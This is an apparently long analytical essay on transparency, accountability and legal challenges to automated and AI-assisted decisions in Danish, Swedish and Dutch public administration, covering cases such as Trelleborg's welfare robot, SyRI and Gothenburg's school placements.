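All of these conditions depend on the authority knowing where its staff use AI. In July 2026 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that an employee of Glostrup municipality had used AI in handling a case and that the decision contained an AI-generated passage. According to Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Glostrup Kommunes anvendelse af AI* (2026), the municipality called this a clear mistake. Its guidelines, which it said it was making clearer, allowed staff to use AI, but not for casework or for making decisions or assessments. DR's headline suggests that a man called Jonas, who was certain that the municipality had used AI, noticed the problem before the municipality did.

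Formally, a human had made the decision, but that same person had also added the text that needed checking. A colleague who read the draft might have looked for spelling mistakes and missing appeal instructions without suspecting that a language model had written a passage about the resident's circumstances.

The ombudsman wrote to the municipality on 16 August to ask how and for what purpose the employee had used AI, and what information they had typed into it. He also asked how the municipality had made sure that the decision was correct and that it had met its duties to keep notes, investigate the case, act objectively and give reasons. He asked whether staff had used AI in other cases, which tools they could access, and how the municipality ensured that they followed the guidelines. He requested a copy of the guidelines and a reply by 11 October. A search in early December found no published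 reply, though the municipality may have answered him directly.

What the employee typed in also matters for privacy. Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority, announced on 1 December in *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) that it was paying closer attention to publicly available AI tools, after many reports that companies and authorities had unintentionally processed personal data with them. The ombudsman's letter does not identify the tool used in Glostrup.

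An authority can permit AI in casework rather than forbid it. *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet*, a note from the Danish state's IT agency, Statens It, treats drafting letters and decisions with Microsoft's Copilot as one possible use. An authority that openly permits this can require staff to mark generated passages and check them against the file. A ban it cannot enforce may only encourage staff not to mention using AI.

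### Nobody between the answer and the resident

In Glostrup, an official could at least have read the passage before the decision went out. But when Maja asks a chatbot about her savings, she expects a reply within seconds. If an employee had to approve each answer first, she might wait until the next morning, as she might with an email.

Maja becomes the only person who reads the answer before somebody acts on it, and she meets almost none of the conditions for useful review. She asks because she does not know the rule, she may have no other source to check the answer against, and if she never applies, she gets no feedback on the answer. The American caseworkers had training and could question a suggestion before passing it on to a client.

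A municipality can still check the content of a language-model chatbot in advance by approving the documents it draws on and testing it with sample questions. Nava PBC instructs its chatbot to use only the hand-picked official documents that caseworkers are trained on, so that it does not give somebody in California the rules for Texas. However, the model may still summarise approved documents incorrectly.

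It can also transfer the conversation to a person, as Odense's telephone robot does. A resident can ask for a transfer, or the software can transfer anyone who mentions a deadline or an eviction. But a wrong answer that is clear and confidently worded gives Maja no reason to ask for an employee and doesn't prompt the software to transfer her.

The remaining option is for staff to check afterwards, by reading a sample of conversations, comparing the answers with the rules and correcting the source text or the instructions. This helps the next person who asks about savings, but it helps Maja only if the municipality reads her conversation while she can still apply and has a way to reach her.

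## Who was allowed to see how the systems worked?

Employees who check a sample of chatbot conversations can see what residents asked and what the software replied. People outside the authority have to ask for access, and what they have received has differed greatly between Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands.

An authority can disclose four things about a system: its existence (that the authority uses it, and for what purpose), its logic (the rules or formulas that turn information into an output), its data (the types of information and the individual records that go in), and its measured performance (how often the output is wrong, and for whom). To correct the housing benefit that the robot subtracted from her assistance, Maja would need to know that a robot did the calculation and which figure it used. The source code would not help her, but a lawyer and a programmer could use it to check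 whether the robot follows the law.

### A film, a picture and a complaint

Trelleborg introduced its social assistance robot in 2017. Caseworkers still handled first applications, and the robot took over monthly renewals. The number of officials working on applications fell from eleven to three. That year 450 people stopped relying on social assistance, compared with about 168 five years earlier, though the municipality credited much of this to a wider programme for the long-term unemployed.

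During planning, employees drew the robot together on a flip chart and named it Ernst. Residents took no part in the development, and the municipality said they often noticed no change except the speed. The project leader said in 2018 that Trelleborg had no fully automated decisions, because an official judged whether each applicant was available for work and remained responsible for the case. But the robot handled 30% of digital applications entirely.

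An authority that defines automation this narrowly can truthfully say it has none. In *Tracking algorithms in the social welfare system*, Kaun (2020) asked all 321 Swedish public agencies where they used automated decision-making. Of the 213 that replied, 15 reported using it, close to the National Audit Office's count of 13 for 2019. But a third of the agencies did not answer in time or could not be reached, and each agency that replied decided for itself what counted as automated decision-making.

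Simon Vinge, chief economist at the social workers' union Akademikerförbundet SSR, already knew that the robot existed, and in June 2018 he began asking how it made decisions. He wanted "meaningful information", a phrase from a Swedish government report on digital administration, rather than source code, and he argued that people without programming skills had to be able to understand the information. The municipality met him several times and showed him a short film. He then asked for screenshots of what caseworkers saw.

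After almost a year without an answer, Vinge complained to the Swedish parliamentary ombudsman. Trelleborg then sent him a picture of the robot's decision tree, the sequence of questions that leads to an outcome. The complaint seems to have prompted this without a ruling, since Vinge had heard nothing from the ombudsman by the autumn of 2020.

Vinge and the union's chair, Heike Erkers, had meanwhile argued in a newspaper that the municipality's rules on who may decide cases did not cover a robot, and that its decisions were therefore illegal. They could argue this without the code or the decision tree because they only needed to know that software was making decisions.

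### The journalist who asked for the code

Fredrik Ramel, a journalist at Swedish public radio, wanted the source code itself. Trelleborg did not provide it, and the Danish company that wrote it sent him back to the municipality. He made a formal request under the principle of public access to official documents, which Sweden adopted in 1766. When that failed too, he took the case to the Administrative Court of Appeal in Gothenburg.

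In February 2020 the court ruled in his favour. The company had developed the software for Trelleborg's particular needs and the municipality now owned it, so there was no supplier still licensing it whose commercial interests needed protection. The court also found that releasing the code would not harm any individual. The code was therefore an official document like any other. This reasoning is much less useful to someone who wants to see a program that an authority only uses under licence.

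Once the ruling was public, journalists at the weekly *Dagens Samhälle* also asked for the code. The municipality forwarded their request to the company, which sent the files without anyone checking them for sensitive information. The files contained names, personal identity numbers and details of home care for older people. J++'s *Algorithm investigations* (2020), a summary by the data journalists who examined the material, puts the number of people affected in the hundreds. One of the articles it lists reports that Trelleborg notified the authorities of the leak.

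The court's assurance that nobody would be harmed was reasonable for the robot's rules but not for these records. Although the leak is a good reason to inspect files before releasing them, it is a poor argument for keeping code secret, because the personal data should never have been in the code and was discovered only through an outside request.

Source code shows which conditions a program applies and in what order. Anyone who read the code of Nav's disability benefit system could have seen that it had no step for exempt holiday pay. But the code would not have explained the Swedish employment service's unfounded threats to jobseekers, which happened when staff forgot to enter a paper form a second time.

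Disclosing the system's logic settled both disputes in Trelleborg. Vinge received a picture of it, and Ramel received the code. Neither the picture nor the code shows what share of refusals were wrong.

### Three documents with gaps

Udbetaling Danmark uses machine learning models to choose which cases of parental benefit, child supplements and pensions its staff should examine. In March 2022 a journalist asked for the documentation, which describes the information and formulas the models use. Nine days later the agency released three documents with parts withheld.

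Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Udbetaling Danmark kunne undtage oplysninger fra aktindsigt* (2022) reports that Udbetaling Danmark called the full documentation and source code a concrete manual for getting around its checks. The agency conceded that the average citizen would not understand the mathematics, but pointed out that organised criminals had tried to defraud the Danish benefits system before. It also said that, in its experience, some people arranged their affairs to avoid checks.

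The journalist replied that nobody could evade the models without understanding the mathematics, and that several of the items they used were hard or impossible for a person to change. The journalist also argued that citizens can trust the state only if they know how it uses their data.

Danish law lets an authority withhold information when releasing it would create a close risk of significant harm to public checks. According to the ombudsman, this provision does not require the authority to weigh that risk against the public's interest in knowing, so the argument about trust had no effect. He wrote that his office lacked the specialist knowledge to judge whether these details would help anyone cheat. He could criticise the agency's judgment only in special circumstances, and he found none.

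The journalist therefore obtained part of the logic and some information about the data. The rest stayed secret on the agency's word, and nobody independent of the agency had tested whether releasing it would be dangerous.

### Facts the agency called wrong

The next dispute began in 2023, when the Danish data protection authority sent public bodies a questionnaire about their use of AI. Udbetaling Danmark described six systems for checking benefits, including sickness benefit and cash benefit. A journalist obtained these answers from the regulator and in April 2024 asked Udbetaling Danmark for the impact assessments, risk analyses and other documents behind them.

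The central document was an impact assessment dated 20 June 2023. It was exempt from disclosure because it was internal, but an authority must still release any facts in such a document that are relevant to the case. Udbetaling Danmark released a large amount of information but left out some factual statements that it considered wrong and therefore irrelevant. It said the employee who wrote the assessment had been misinformed. It also added the word "can" to several headings before releasing them, because it considered the originals incorrect.

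Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Myndigheder kan ikke generelt undlade at ekstrahere forkerte oplysninger* (2025) rejected both practices. The final version contained the incorrect facts, and the agency had used them to assess the risks to people's rights. The public could not check the grounds for official decisions if authorities were generally free to remove information they later found to be wrong. An authority that fears a misunderstanding can attach an explanation, but it has to hand over the document as it stands. In February 2025 the ombudsman found significant errors in the agency's handling of the request, recommended that it reopen the case and asked for a copy of the new decision.

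The agency's defence was more revealing than the headings it had changed, because it showed that the agency had assessed the risks of its AI checks using facts it no longer believed. The agency had based its answers to the data protection authority on the same facts, so it may have misinformed the authority too, though the ombudsman did not examine this.

A principle about the record of the agency's own reasoning settled this dispute. It covers the systems' existence, logic and data. The request did not mention error rates, and even a complete set of these documents might not have shown whether the models discriminate.

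### How far the evasion argument goes

In the second case, Udbetaling Danmark again withheld information because people might use it to evade checks. During the ombudsman's investigation, it released much of an annex about the tools it uses for checks, along with parts of the assessment itself. The ombudsman again accepted its reason for withholding the rest. At least some of the agency's original claims to secrecy were evidently too broad, and it took an outside inquiry to make the agency reconsider them.

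The reason is a good one for some details. One of the agency's examples was what it looks for when it checks whether a recipient is single, including other people's circumstances. A couple who knew exactly which registers and signs the agency compared could remove those signs and keep living together.

Suppose a hypothetical model gives recipients a higher score if they are older, were born in certain places or have recently changed address several times. Nobody can change their age or birthplace to escape a check, so the agency could safely disclose that the model uses them. A person planning fraud could avoid moving, but knowing that the fourth move triggers an investigation would help them far more than knowing that moves count. The agency could therefore publish the types of information the model uses and withhold the exact weights and thresholds.

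Publishing a system's measured performance does almost nothing to help people cheat. If an agency publishes that 60% of its flags are wrong, or that it wrongly flags women more often than men, nobody learns how to avoid a flag. The one exception is the share of fraud that the system finds, because a very low figure might encourage people to commit fraud. An agency could withhold that figure and still publish how many innocent people it investigates in each group.

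Such figures were enough to expose the bias against women in Försäkringskassan's model, although journalists never saw its inputs. By contrast, the Dutch parliamentary inquiry received the childcare benefits model's scorecards but none of its results.

The argument is weakest for rule-based benefit decisions. Trelleborg's robot is supposed to apply the conditions in the law, so an applicant who adapts to meet them is simply qualifying for assistance.

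Where secrecy is justified, someone with statistical expertise still has to see the withheld parts on the public's behalf. Complaining to the ombudsman about access could not provide this expert review. Secrecy also counted against the Dutch state in the court case over SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud.

### The Dutch register

The Netherlands publishes information about the algorithms its authorities use without waiting for a request. Authorities describe them in a public national register, which opened in 2022. The register grew from 675 algorithms at the start of 2025 to 1,000 by September, according to the interior ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van BZK, 2025).

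No general law requires an authority to list anything. In the same letter, the state secretary rejected a statutory duty for now, preferring agreements between authorities, along with standards that auditors can check. Ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

Algorithm Register's *Virtual municipality assistant Gem*, the entry for a chatbot that several municipalities share, is a good example of the information readers get. In it, Rotterdam explains that the chatbot's answers come from a national library, which the city's staff can adapt to local circumstances. Machine learning selects the answer that best fits the question, and an employee takes over if none fits well enough. When users mark an answer as helpful, the software becomes more likely to choose it again. The entry names Tilburg municipality as the provider and links to the code.

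Rotterdam's entry on Gem, a chat assistant, discloses that it exists and describes much of its logic. The city left the fields for data, considerations and impact assessment empty, adding only that the algorithm is low-risk and processes no personal data. The absence of personal data is hard to guarantee when residents can type whatever they like into a chat window. The entry has no figure for how often Gem picks the wrong answer. Tilburg classes the same assistant as an "impactful" algorithm, while Rotterdam and Velsen put it under "other".

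Rotterdam's blank fields are typical. In October 2026 Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported on two studies by the central government's audit service. The auditors examined 37 entries from ten central government bodies and found that:

- the administrative fields were almost always in order
- the impact assessment field was empty in two thirds of entries
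- the field for considerations listed almost only advantages
- outsiders could not follow a third of the entries

Half of the ten bodies had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought, and it was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register them. None of the ten was a municipality, but municipalities buy much of their software and use the same register, so they may well lack such a procedure too.

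The other study examined how eight central bodies used the government's guidance on algorithms. Only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. Better forms will not fix this, because an authority cannot publish results it has not measured.

Nobody knows what share of all government algorithms the register contains, but some agencies have counted their own. In 2025 the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) reported that the tax office had 84 impactful algorithms. The tax office had dealt with 39 of them and, after combining some, had published 35 entries. According to a ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer, the enterprise agency RVO had identified 38 algorithms and published nine, though some of the others may not have needed an entry.

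The benefits branch of the tax office, now a separate agency, was due to register its algorithms in 2026. On 5 December Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) relayed a report in de Volkskrant that one was still missing from the register. Since 2022 the agency has used this algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and to offer them personal help. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. Staff looking for abuse could also read the helpers' notes. Parents cannot learn this from the register, though they would want to know it before deciding whether to speak openly to a helper.

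The interior ministry says the register is mainly for citizens but increasingly serves other authorities, regulators and researchers. Its letter gives no visitor numbers. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study of actual and potential users, adds organisations and the media to the groups meant to keep watch on the government. The register helped the Volkskrant journalists do this because they could treat a missing entry as news. It is less useful to a resident with a refusal letter, because it describes systems rather than individual cases. Maja could learn that her municipality uses a risk score but not whether the score had selected her. One safeguard listed in a 2026 letter from Ministerie van BZK is that people can find out about an automated risk selection when a decision follows it.

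Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says public bodies are often more open about algorithms than others, while smaller organisations lag behind because they lack staff. It has called on the new cabinet to invest in the register.

Denmark's municipal association, KL, keeps a map of its members' AI projects. A municipality can use a map like this to find a neighbour to call before it buys a chatbot, and a journalist or an ombudsman can use it to decide where to start asking questions. The map mainly shows which projects exist. Because it covers AI projects, it is the wrong place to look for rule-based systems such as KY, the benefits system that sent faulty letters in Copenhagen. The Dutch register accepts algorithms of every kind. Authorities describe their own systems in both the map and the register, so neither can replace a request for documents.

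### What to ask for when the system is a language model

A municipality that runs a chatbot on a language model can disclose the same four things, but they take a different form.

| What is disclosed | Equivalent for the chatbot | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Supplier, model and version, with dates of use | Which system answered a resident on a given day |
| Logic | The municipality's written instructions to the model, and the search settings | Whether the instructions require it to mention exceptions or refer people to staff |
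| Data | The source documents, with dates | Whether the exception for small savings was in the material when Maja asked |
| Measured performance | Test questions with answers and scores, and logs of real conversations | How often answers are wrong, and on which subjects |

Source code would be less useful for overseeing a language model than it was in Trelleborg. The program that connects a website to the model may contain no rules about benefits, and even someone with full access to the model cannot tell from inspecting it what it will answer. Test results have to take the place of the decision tree that Vinge used. They are valid only for the version that produced them, so a score is of little use unless the municipality also publishes the version and date.

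The municipality usually does not own the model, which would make the model harder to obtain under the Gothenburg court's reasoning. But municipal staff normally write or approve the chatbot's instructions and the web pages, and the municipality can make publication of the model version and test results a condition of the contract. The argument that disclosure helps people evade checks hardly applies, because a chatbot that explains the rules on savings performs no secret check. Knowing the instructions may make it easier to trick the chatbot into a strange answer, which is a reason to keep passwords and personal data out of the instructions.

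Chat logs need more care because residents may type in their identity number, an illness or the name of a violent partner. The Trelleborg files show what can happen when nobody checks material before releasing it. Test questions written by staff contain no real person's details, so the municipality can publish them with the chatbot's answers. An experienced benefits adviser who read them would quickly notice that the exception for small savings was missing.

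## What could courts and regulators stop?

Understanding a system, or knowing that an authority is hiding how it works, helps people only if somebody has the power to intervene. In 2018 a coalition of Dutch organisations asked a court to strike down a whole fraud detection system, and the coalition won without seeing the system's risk model. In 2020 a Swedish mother asked a court to invalidate her city's automated school placements, but she lost, largely because she had never seen the code.

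Both cases went further than an ordinary appeal. An appeal could correct Maja's payment, but the robot would repeat its error with the next applicant. A challenge to the system itself could prevent that, if the law provides a procedure for it and the challenger can prove what the system does.

### How SyRI linked people's files

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, linked government files to find people worth investigating for fraud with benefits or taxes, or for breaches of labour law. The judgment, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes how a project ran:

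1. Two or more authorities, such as a municipality and the tax office, asked the minister of social affairs to use SyRI for a particular project.
2. A foundation that handles data for municipalities replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes and linked the files.
3. Software compared the linked files with a risk model. Each indicator that applied to a person earned points, with more points for rarer indicators, and a total above a fixed threshold produced a potential hit.
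4. The foundation decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who removed false ones.
5. The minister sent the authorities a risk report on each person who remained.

One indicator might be that somebody received social assistance as a single person and a health care allowance as part of a married couple. The law required the minister to announce each project in the Government Gazette, but nobody had to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report about them. A report could stay in a register for two years, and people learned of it only if they asked or if an investigation followed.

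The claimants were a lawyers' human rights organisation (NJCM), two civil rights and privacy groups, an association of psychotherapists' practices, the national council of benefit clients and two writers. The trade union federation FNV joined them. The court declared the claims of the client council and the writers inadmissible. The other organisations could sue on behalf of the people whose interests they represented, without having to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone.

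### Why the court struck it down

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a recognised aim and is necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate to that aim.

The state won several of these points. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing social need, citing an undisputed €153 million in social security fraud. It agreed that authorities should use new technology to fight fraud. The claimants argued that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the court did not require the state to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

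The state lost on proportionality. The law did not specify which facts could raise a person's risk, what type of algorithm the model used or how it had been validated. The state would not disclose the model because people might adjust their behaviour, which was also Udbetaling Danmark's reason for withholding documents. The state told the court that SyRI merely compared existing files using a simple decision tree. The court assumed that SyRI was not using self-learning software at the time, but it could not verify how the model worked, and the law allowed for self-learning later.

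The Danish ombudsman accepted the evasion argument because he only had to decide whether the access law allowed secrecy. The Dutch court had to decide whether the state had justified an intrusion into people's lives, so withholding the model weakened the state's case. Without the model, the court found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, and it could not tell whether the safeguards against discrimination were adequate. The state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would make biased links based on low income or an immigrant background. Analysts checked for false hits, but this did not satisfy the court because how they made the final selection was also secret.

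The amount of data was the other main problem. Authorities could draw on 17 categories, including debts, education, health insurance and compliance history, and the court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that did not qualify. Each authority assessed only whether its own files were necessary for a project, and no independent body assessed the combined set beforehand. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding. The state also made no separate impact assessment for any of the five projects it had started under the law.

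The ruling was limited, as the table shows. The court found that nobody could rule out discrimination by SyRI, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It objected to the lack of insight into the risk model "or at least" the lack of other safeguards to make up for it, and it did not require the state to publish its risk models in every case. A state that let an independent body test a secret model might therefore satisfy the same court.

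| What the claimants wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Strike out the provisions that created SyRI | Granted |
| Strike out the general provision that lets authorities exchange data against fraud | Refused |
| Disclose the risk models used in two projects | Refused, because a separate administrative procedure exists for such requests |
| Destroy all personal data collected for SyRI | Refused as too general |

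The court also said that using risk profiles does not in itself violate Article 8. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

### What replaced SyRI

Most of the practice around SyRI could continue after the judgment. Dutch authorities had been sending joint investigation teams into selected neighbourhoods since 2003. Between 2008 and 2014 they ran 160 such projects, only 22 of which used SyRI or its precursor. The court left the provision on exchanging data in force, so the authorities could still combine files without SyRI.

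Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found that SyRI-style mass profiling had resurfaced despite the ruling. According to a newsletter from Lighthouse Reports (2024), officials in Kerkrade targeted neighbourhoods where many people received welfare. One of their risk indicators was being a single mother on welfare whose child's father was unknown, and a flag could lead to a house check. Venlo continued a project targeting migrant workers although the city's own data protection officer had criticised it. The government announced in November 2023, more than three and a half years after the judgment, that it would halt all neighbourhood-oriented projects against benefit fraud. The announcement followed months of reporting by Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch investigative programme Argos.

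Meanwhile, parliament was considering a broader data-sharing law. Critics called it "Super-SyRI", and OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* warned that it would allow algorithmic analysis of even larger pools of data, some of it from private parties. The nickname fits the law's method but is misleading about its purpose, because the law does not recreate SyRI as a general instrument for finding benefit fraud. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it covers four existing partnerships that deal with organised crime, money laundering, criminal assets, and care and safety.

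The act has applied since 1 March 2025. Computable reports that people are notified when the organisations exchange their data, as they never were under SyRI. The data protection authority had objected to several drafts. FNV and the national client council, which had opposed SyRI in court, feared that the act would lead to new benefits scandals.

The judgment therefore stopped one legal instrument and gave parliament a list of safeguards to consider next time, but authorities continued to single out poor neighbourhoods. OpenGlobalRights attributes this practice to a political climate in which officials view immigrants and people with low incomes as suspects, and the Kerkrade indicator is a good example of that climate.

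### Gothenburg's school placements

In the spring of 2020, Gothenburg used software for the first time to allocate school places. About 12,000 pupils were due to start or change schools. Swedish law lets parents choose a school unless their choice would displace another child with a justified claim to a place near home. Where distance matters, the city has to measure the route a child would walk or cycle. The software instead measured straight lines, ignoring the large river that runs through Gothenburg.

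Parents saw the results on 30 April. About a hundred children from one central district had places at schools across the river, and some journeys involved a tram, a bus and a boat. Four children who lived in the same block had places at four different schools. Each wrong placement also displaced a child who lived near that school.

Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who researches digital transformation, was the mother of one of these pupils. She describes the case in *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book from the European policy foundation FEPS. In May 2020 she asked the administrative court to review the legality of the whole procedure, including the code, instead of appealing her son's placement. If she had won, the city would have had to allocate all the places again. She argued that the software had made the decisions, which municipalities were not yet allowed to automate, and that it had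 applied the wrong criteria.

Kronblad asked the city for the algorithm in about 20 emails, according to her article for FEPS (2025), but received neither the algorithm nor a formal refusal. The radio journalist Fredrik Ramel had obtained Trelleborg's code through the courts a few months earlier. Kronblad instead collected actual placements and inferred the rule that produced them. If children regularly get places at schools that are close on the map but far away on foot, the software probably measures distance in a straight line.

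The city replied, without submitting any evidence, that the software was only decision support and that the city had done its best to follow parents' wishes. The court nevertheless held that Kronblad had to prove that the decisions were "made by computer software and not by municipal delegates". It found her analysis of the placements insufficient, did not ask the city for the code, and ruled against her.

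The administrative court of appeal refused to hear the case. While Kronblad's appeal to the Supreme Administrative Court was pending, the city's auditors published a report that confirmed her main points. The school authority had ignored warnings from headteachers and the software's developers about straight-line distances. It had made only a few spot checks before it published the results, partly because it feared that staff might change individual placements. The person who had formally made the decisions had not seen them. Kronblad sent the report to the Supreme Administrative Court, which also refused to hear the case and gave no reasons.

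The auditors found that the authority had deliberately avoided having officials review the software's output, which contradicts the city's claim that the software was only decision support. They issued the more serious of their two grades of formal criticism, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021). But they recommended that the city discharge the school board from liability, and their report could not change any placement.

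Some children got a new school without a court ruling. In May 2020, the city apologised and said it was offering places closer to home (Göteborgs Stad, *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan*, 2020). About 875 families had appealed by then, but the city also looked for badly placed children whose parents had not appealed. Kronblad writes that it eventually offered to correct the placements of 450 children who had been sent more than eight kilometres away.

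This reached more people than individual appeals would have, but it corrected only the most extreme distances. The city had promised that no pupil would lose a place they wanted to keep, so it could not rerun the whole allocation. Kronblad estimates that about 700 children had to complete lower secondary school at the wrong school. She was both the claimant and a researcher studying the case, and the account of the proceedings is largely hers, but the auditors independently reached the same conclusions about the software.

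### Who had to prove what

The Dutch organisations won and Kronblad lost, although both faced similar secrecy, mainly because the burden of proof differed. A Dutch statute described SyRI, so nobody could deny that the system existed. Once the court had established that SyRI interfered with private life, the state had to justify the interference, and it could not do that while keeping the model secret. Gothenburg had introduced its software without telling parents, so Kronblad first had to prove that the software had made the decisions, and only the city had the direct evidence.

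This was harder because such school placements go through a legality review, in which the complainant normally has to show that the municipality broke the law. The court can annul the decision but cannot replace it. In an appeal over Swedish social assistance, the court can also replace the decision.

Swedish law already offers a partial solution to the problem of proof. In a later case about a single school placement, Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg (2024) said that the burden of proof can sometimes shift to the municipality, which must be able to explain the basis for its decision. The court cited a precedent from 2010, ten years before Kronblad sued.

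In the 2024 case, the parents wanted their child to attend the school where an older sibling was in third grade. The city's published criteria gave siblings priority, but the city told the court that it had first admitted 21 pupils with "guaranteed places", a category for children with at most one school within the distance limit. The court found no basis for this category in the city's criteria and annulled the placement. The parents did not need the code to win because the city had described its ranking in its defence.

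Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg (2024) annulled another child's placement the same day but dismissed the parent's request for a place at one of two named schools. If the city ranked pupils the same way at its other schools, it may have displaced many children whose parents never appealed, and neither judgment could help them.

Kronblad proposes reversing the burden of proof when an authority uses algorithms, and letting courts review the legality of code. The first proposal is persuasive where only the authority has the evidence, but a full reversal could force a municipality to defend its whole system whenever someone disliked a decision. A more moderate rule would require the complainant to present a pattern that needs explaining, such as children placed across the river. The authority would then have to respond with its specification, its test results and a record of who reviewed the output.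 Kronblad had presented such a pattern, so under this rule the city could not have won by denying that its decisions were automated.

Her second proposal would help even if the burden of proof stayed the same. A court that can only annul placements one by one cannot correct an error that affects all of them, however good the evidence. But reallocating thousands of places would take seats from children who had done nothing wrong, and those children had been at their schools for months by the time the last court refused the case. Courts would therefore need to decide such cases before the school year starts, or at least be able to order the authority to correct the software for the following year.

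### When a score counts as a decision

Kronblad's case depended on whether software had made the decisions, and the same question determines whether Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies. This article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Public authorities usually rely on a national law.

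The Hague court left open whether SyRI fell under Article 22, because it could decide the case under the right to private life. It did hold that a risk report had a significant effect on the person concerned, even if no investigation followed.

The EU's Court of Justice clarified the meaning of "decision" in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a credit information company. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the company cited trade secrecy and explained its method only in general terms. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, so the applicant sued the authority.

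SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decisions. But the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA could deny having made a decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

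The ruling concerned private credit, but its reasoning probably extends to welfare. If a municipality receives 100 fraud flags and its officials open investigations in 98 cases after a glance at the score, the score itself may be the decision, even though an official signs the letter. That is less likely in a municipality where officials read each file and drop 40 cases. Försäkringskassan's argument that a human investigator makes the final decision would not settle the matter, because selecting someone for investigation may already be a decision with significant effects. A court would still have to consider how the selection affects the person, since a request for one missing document affects somebody far less than an unannounced home visit.

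In February 2025 the same court ruled on what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as financially unreliable. The regulation entitles people subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement.

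The court suggested telling the person how different data would have changed the result. For Maja, this might read: "We deducted a registered housing benefit of 2,000 kroner. Without it, your assistance would have been 2,000 kroner higher." She could check this against her own papers. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

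This is a good solution to the problem of secret models, but it would not necessarily have helped Kronblad, because the right to this explanation applies to automated decisions and Gothenburg denied having made any. The person still has to show that software made the decision, or that officials relied on its output so heavily that the SCHUFA ruling applies.

Data protection authorities can investigate this without waiting for an individual to prove it. Their investigations sometimes lead an agency to change its practice before they issue any order, as when Försäkringskassan stopped using its risk model. But the Swedish authority then closed that case without ruling on the model, so other agencies with similar models did not learn what the law allows.

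### Legislatures supply the missing permission

Article 22 allows national law to authorise automated decisions, so an authority can lose a dispute over its legal basis and resume the same practice once parliament passes a law permitting it. Sweden, Finland and Denmark have each created a legal basis for automated decisions, with very different conditions.

When Gothenburg introduced its software, Swedish government agencies could already automate decisions, but municipal committees could delegate decisions only to people. An amendment in force since July 2022 lets municipalities automate decisions too. The amendment would have made Gothenburg's automation lawful, but not its use of straight-line distances. It also did not change the burden of proof, and Kronblad was still calling for reform in 2025.

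Finland set stricter conditions in amendments to its Administrative Procedure Act that took effect in May 2023. An authority may automate a decision only under rules it has fixed in advance on the basis of the law, so a model that derives its own criteria from past cases cannot make the decision. The case must also not require individual judgment, unless an official has already made that part of the assessment. Software could therefore subtract Maja's registered income from a standard amount, but an official would first have to judge whether an unusually high rent was reasonable.

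The Finnish rules also require a free review by a person, unless the automated decision gives the applicant everything they asked for. The authority must tell people that it decided their case automatically. A related law makes the authority document the system, monitor its quality and formally decide to introduce it. Although these duties do not guarantee that the software's rules match the law, they address what went wrong in Gothenburg better than merely permitting automation does, because a parent would know about the software and a court could ask for its rules.

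Denmark's data protection authority held that public bodies need an additional basis in national law when they process personal data with AI, and that this basis must be clearer the more intrusive the processing is. According to KL, an executive order and guidance dated 1 February 2026 supplied that basis for municipal employment services as part of a wider reform. The order covers employment-related work under several laws, including those on cash benefit, sickness benefit and integration. Municipalities may use AI in casework and may also use residents' data to develop and train models.

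The order permits profiling but bans fully automated decisions, and after the SCHUFA ruling these two rules can conflict. If caseworkers almost always follow a profile when they decide what a jobseeker must do, the profile itself may count as a fully automated decision. A municipality can check this only by recording how often its caseworkers depart from the profile and why.

Municipalities must also tell residents that they use AI to process their data. KL says they can do this by referring to a privacy policy that describes the use. This is far less useful than the explanation required in the Austrian case, because a resident who reads the policy learns what the municipality does in general but not how a profile affected them. The order also covers only employment services, so a municipality that wants to process personal data with AI in housing or elderly care needs another legal basis.

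## What did public auditors check, and what did they miss?

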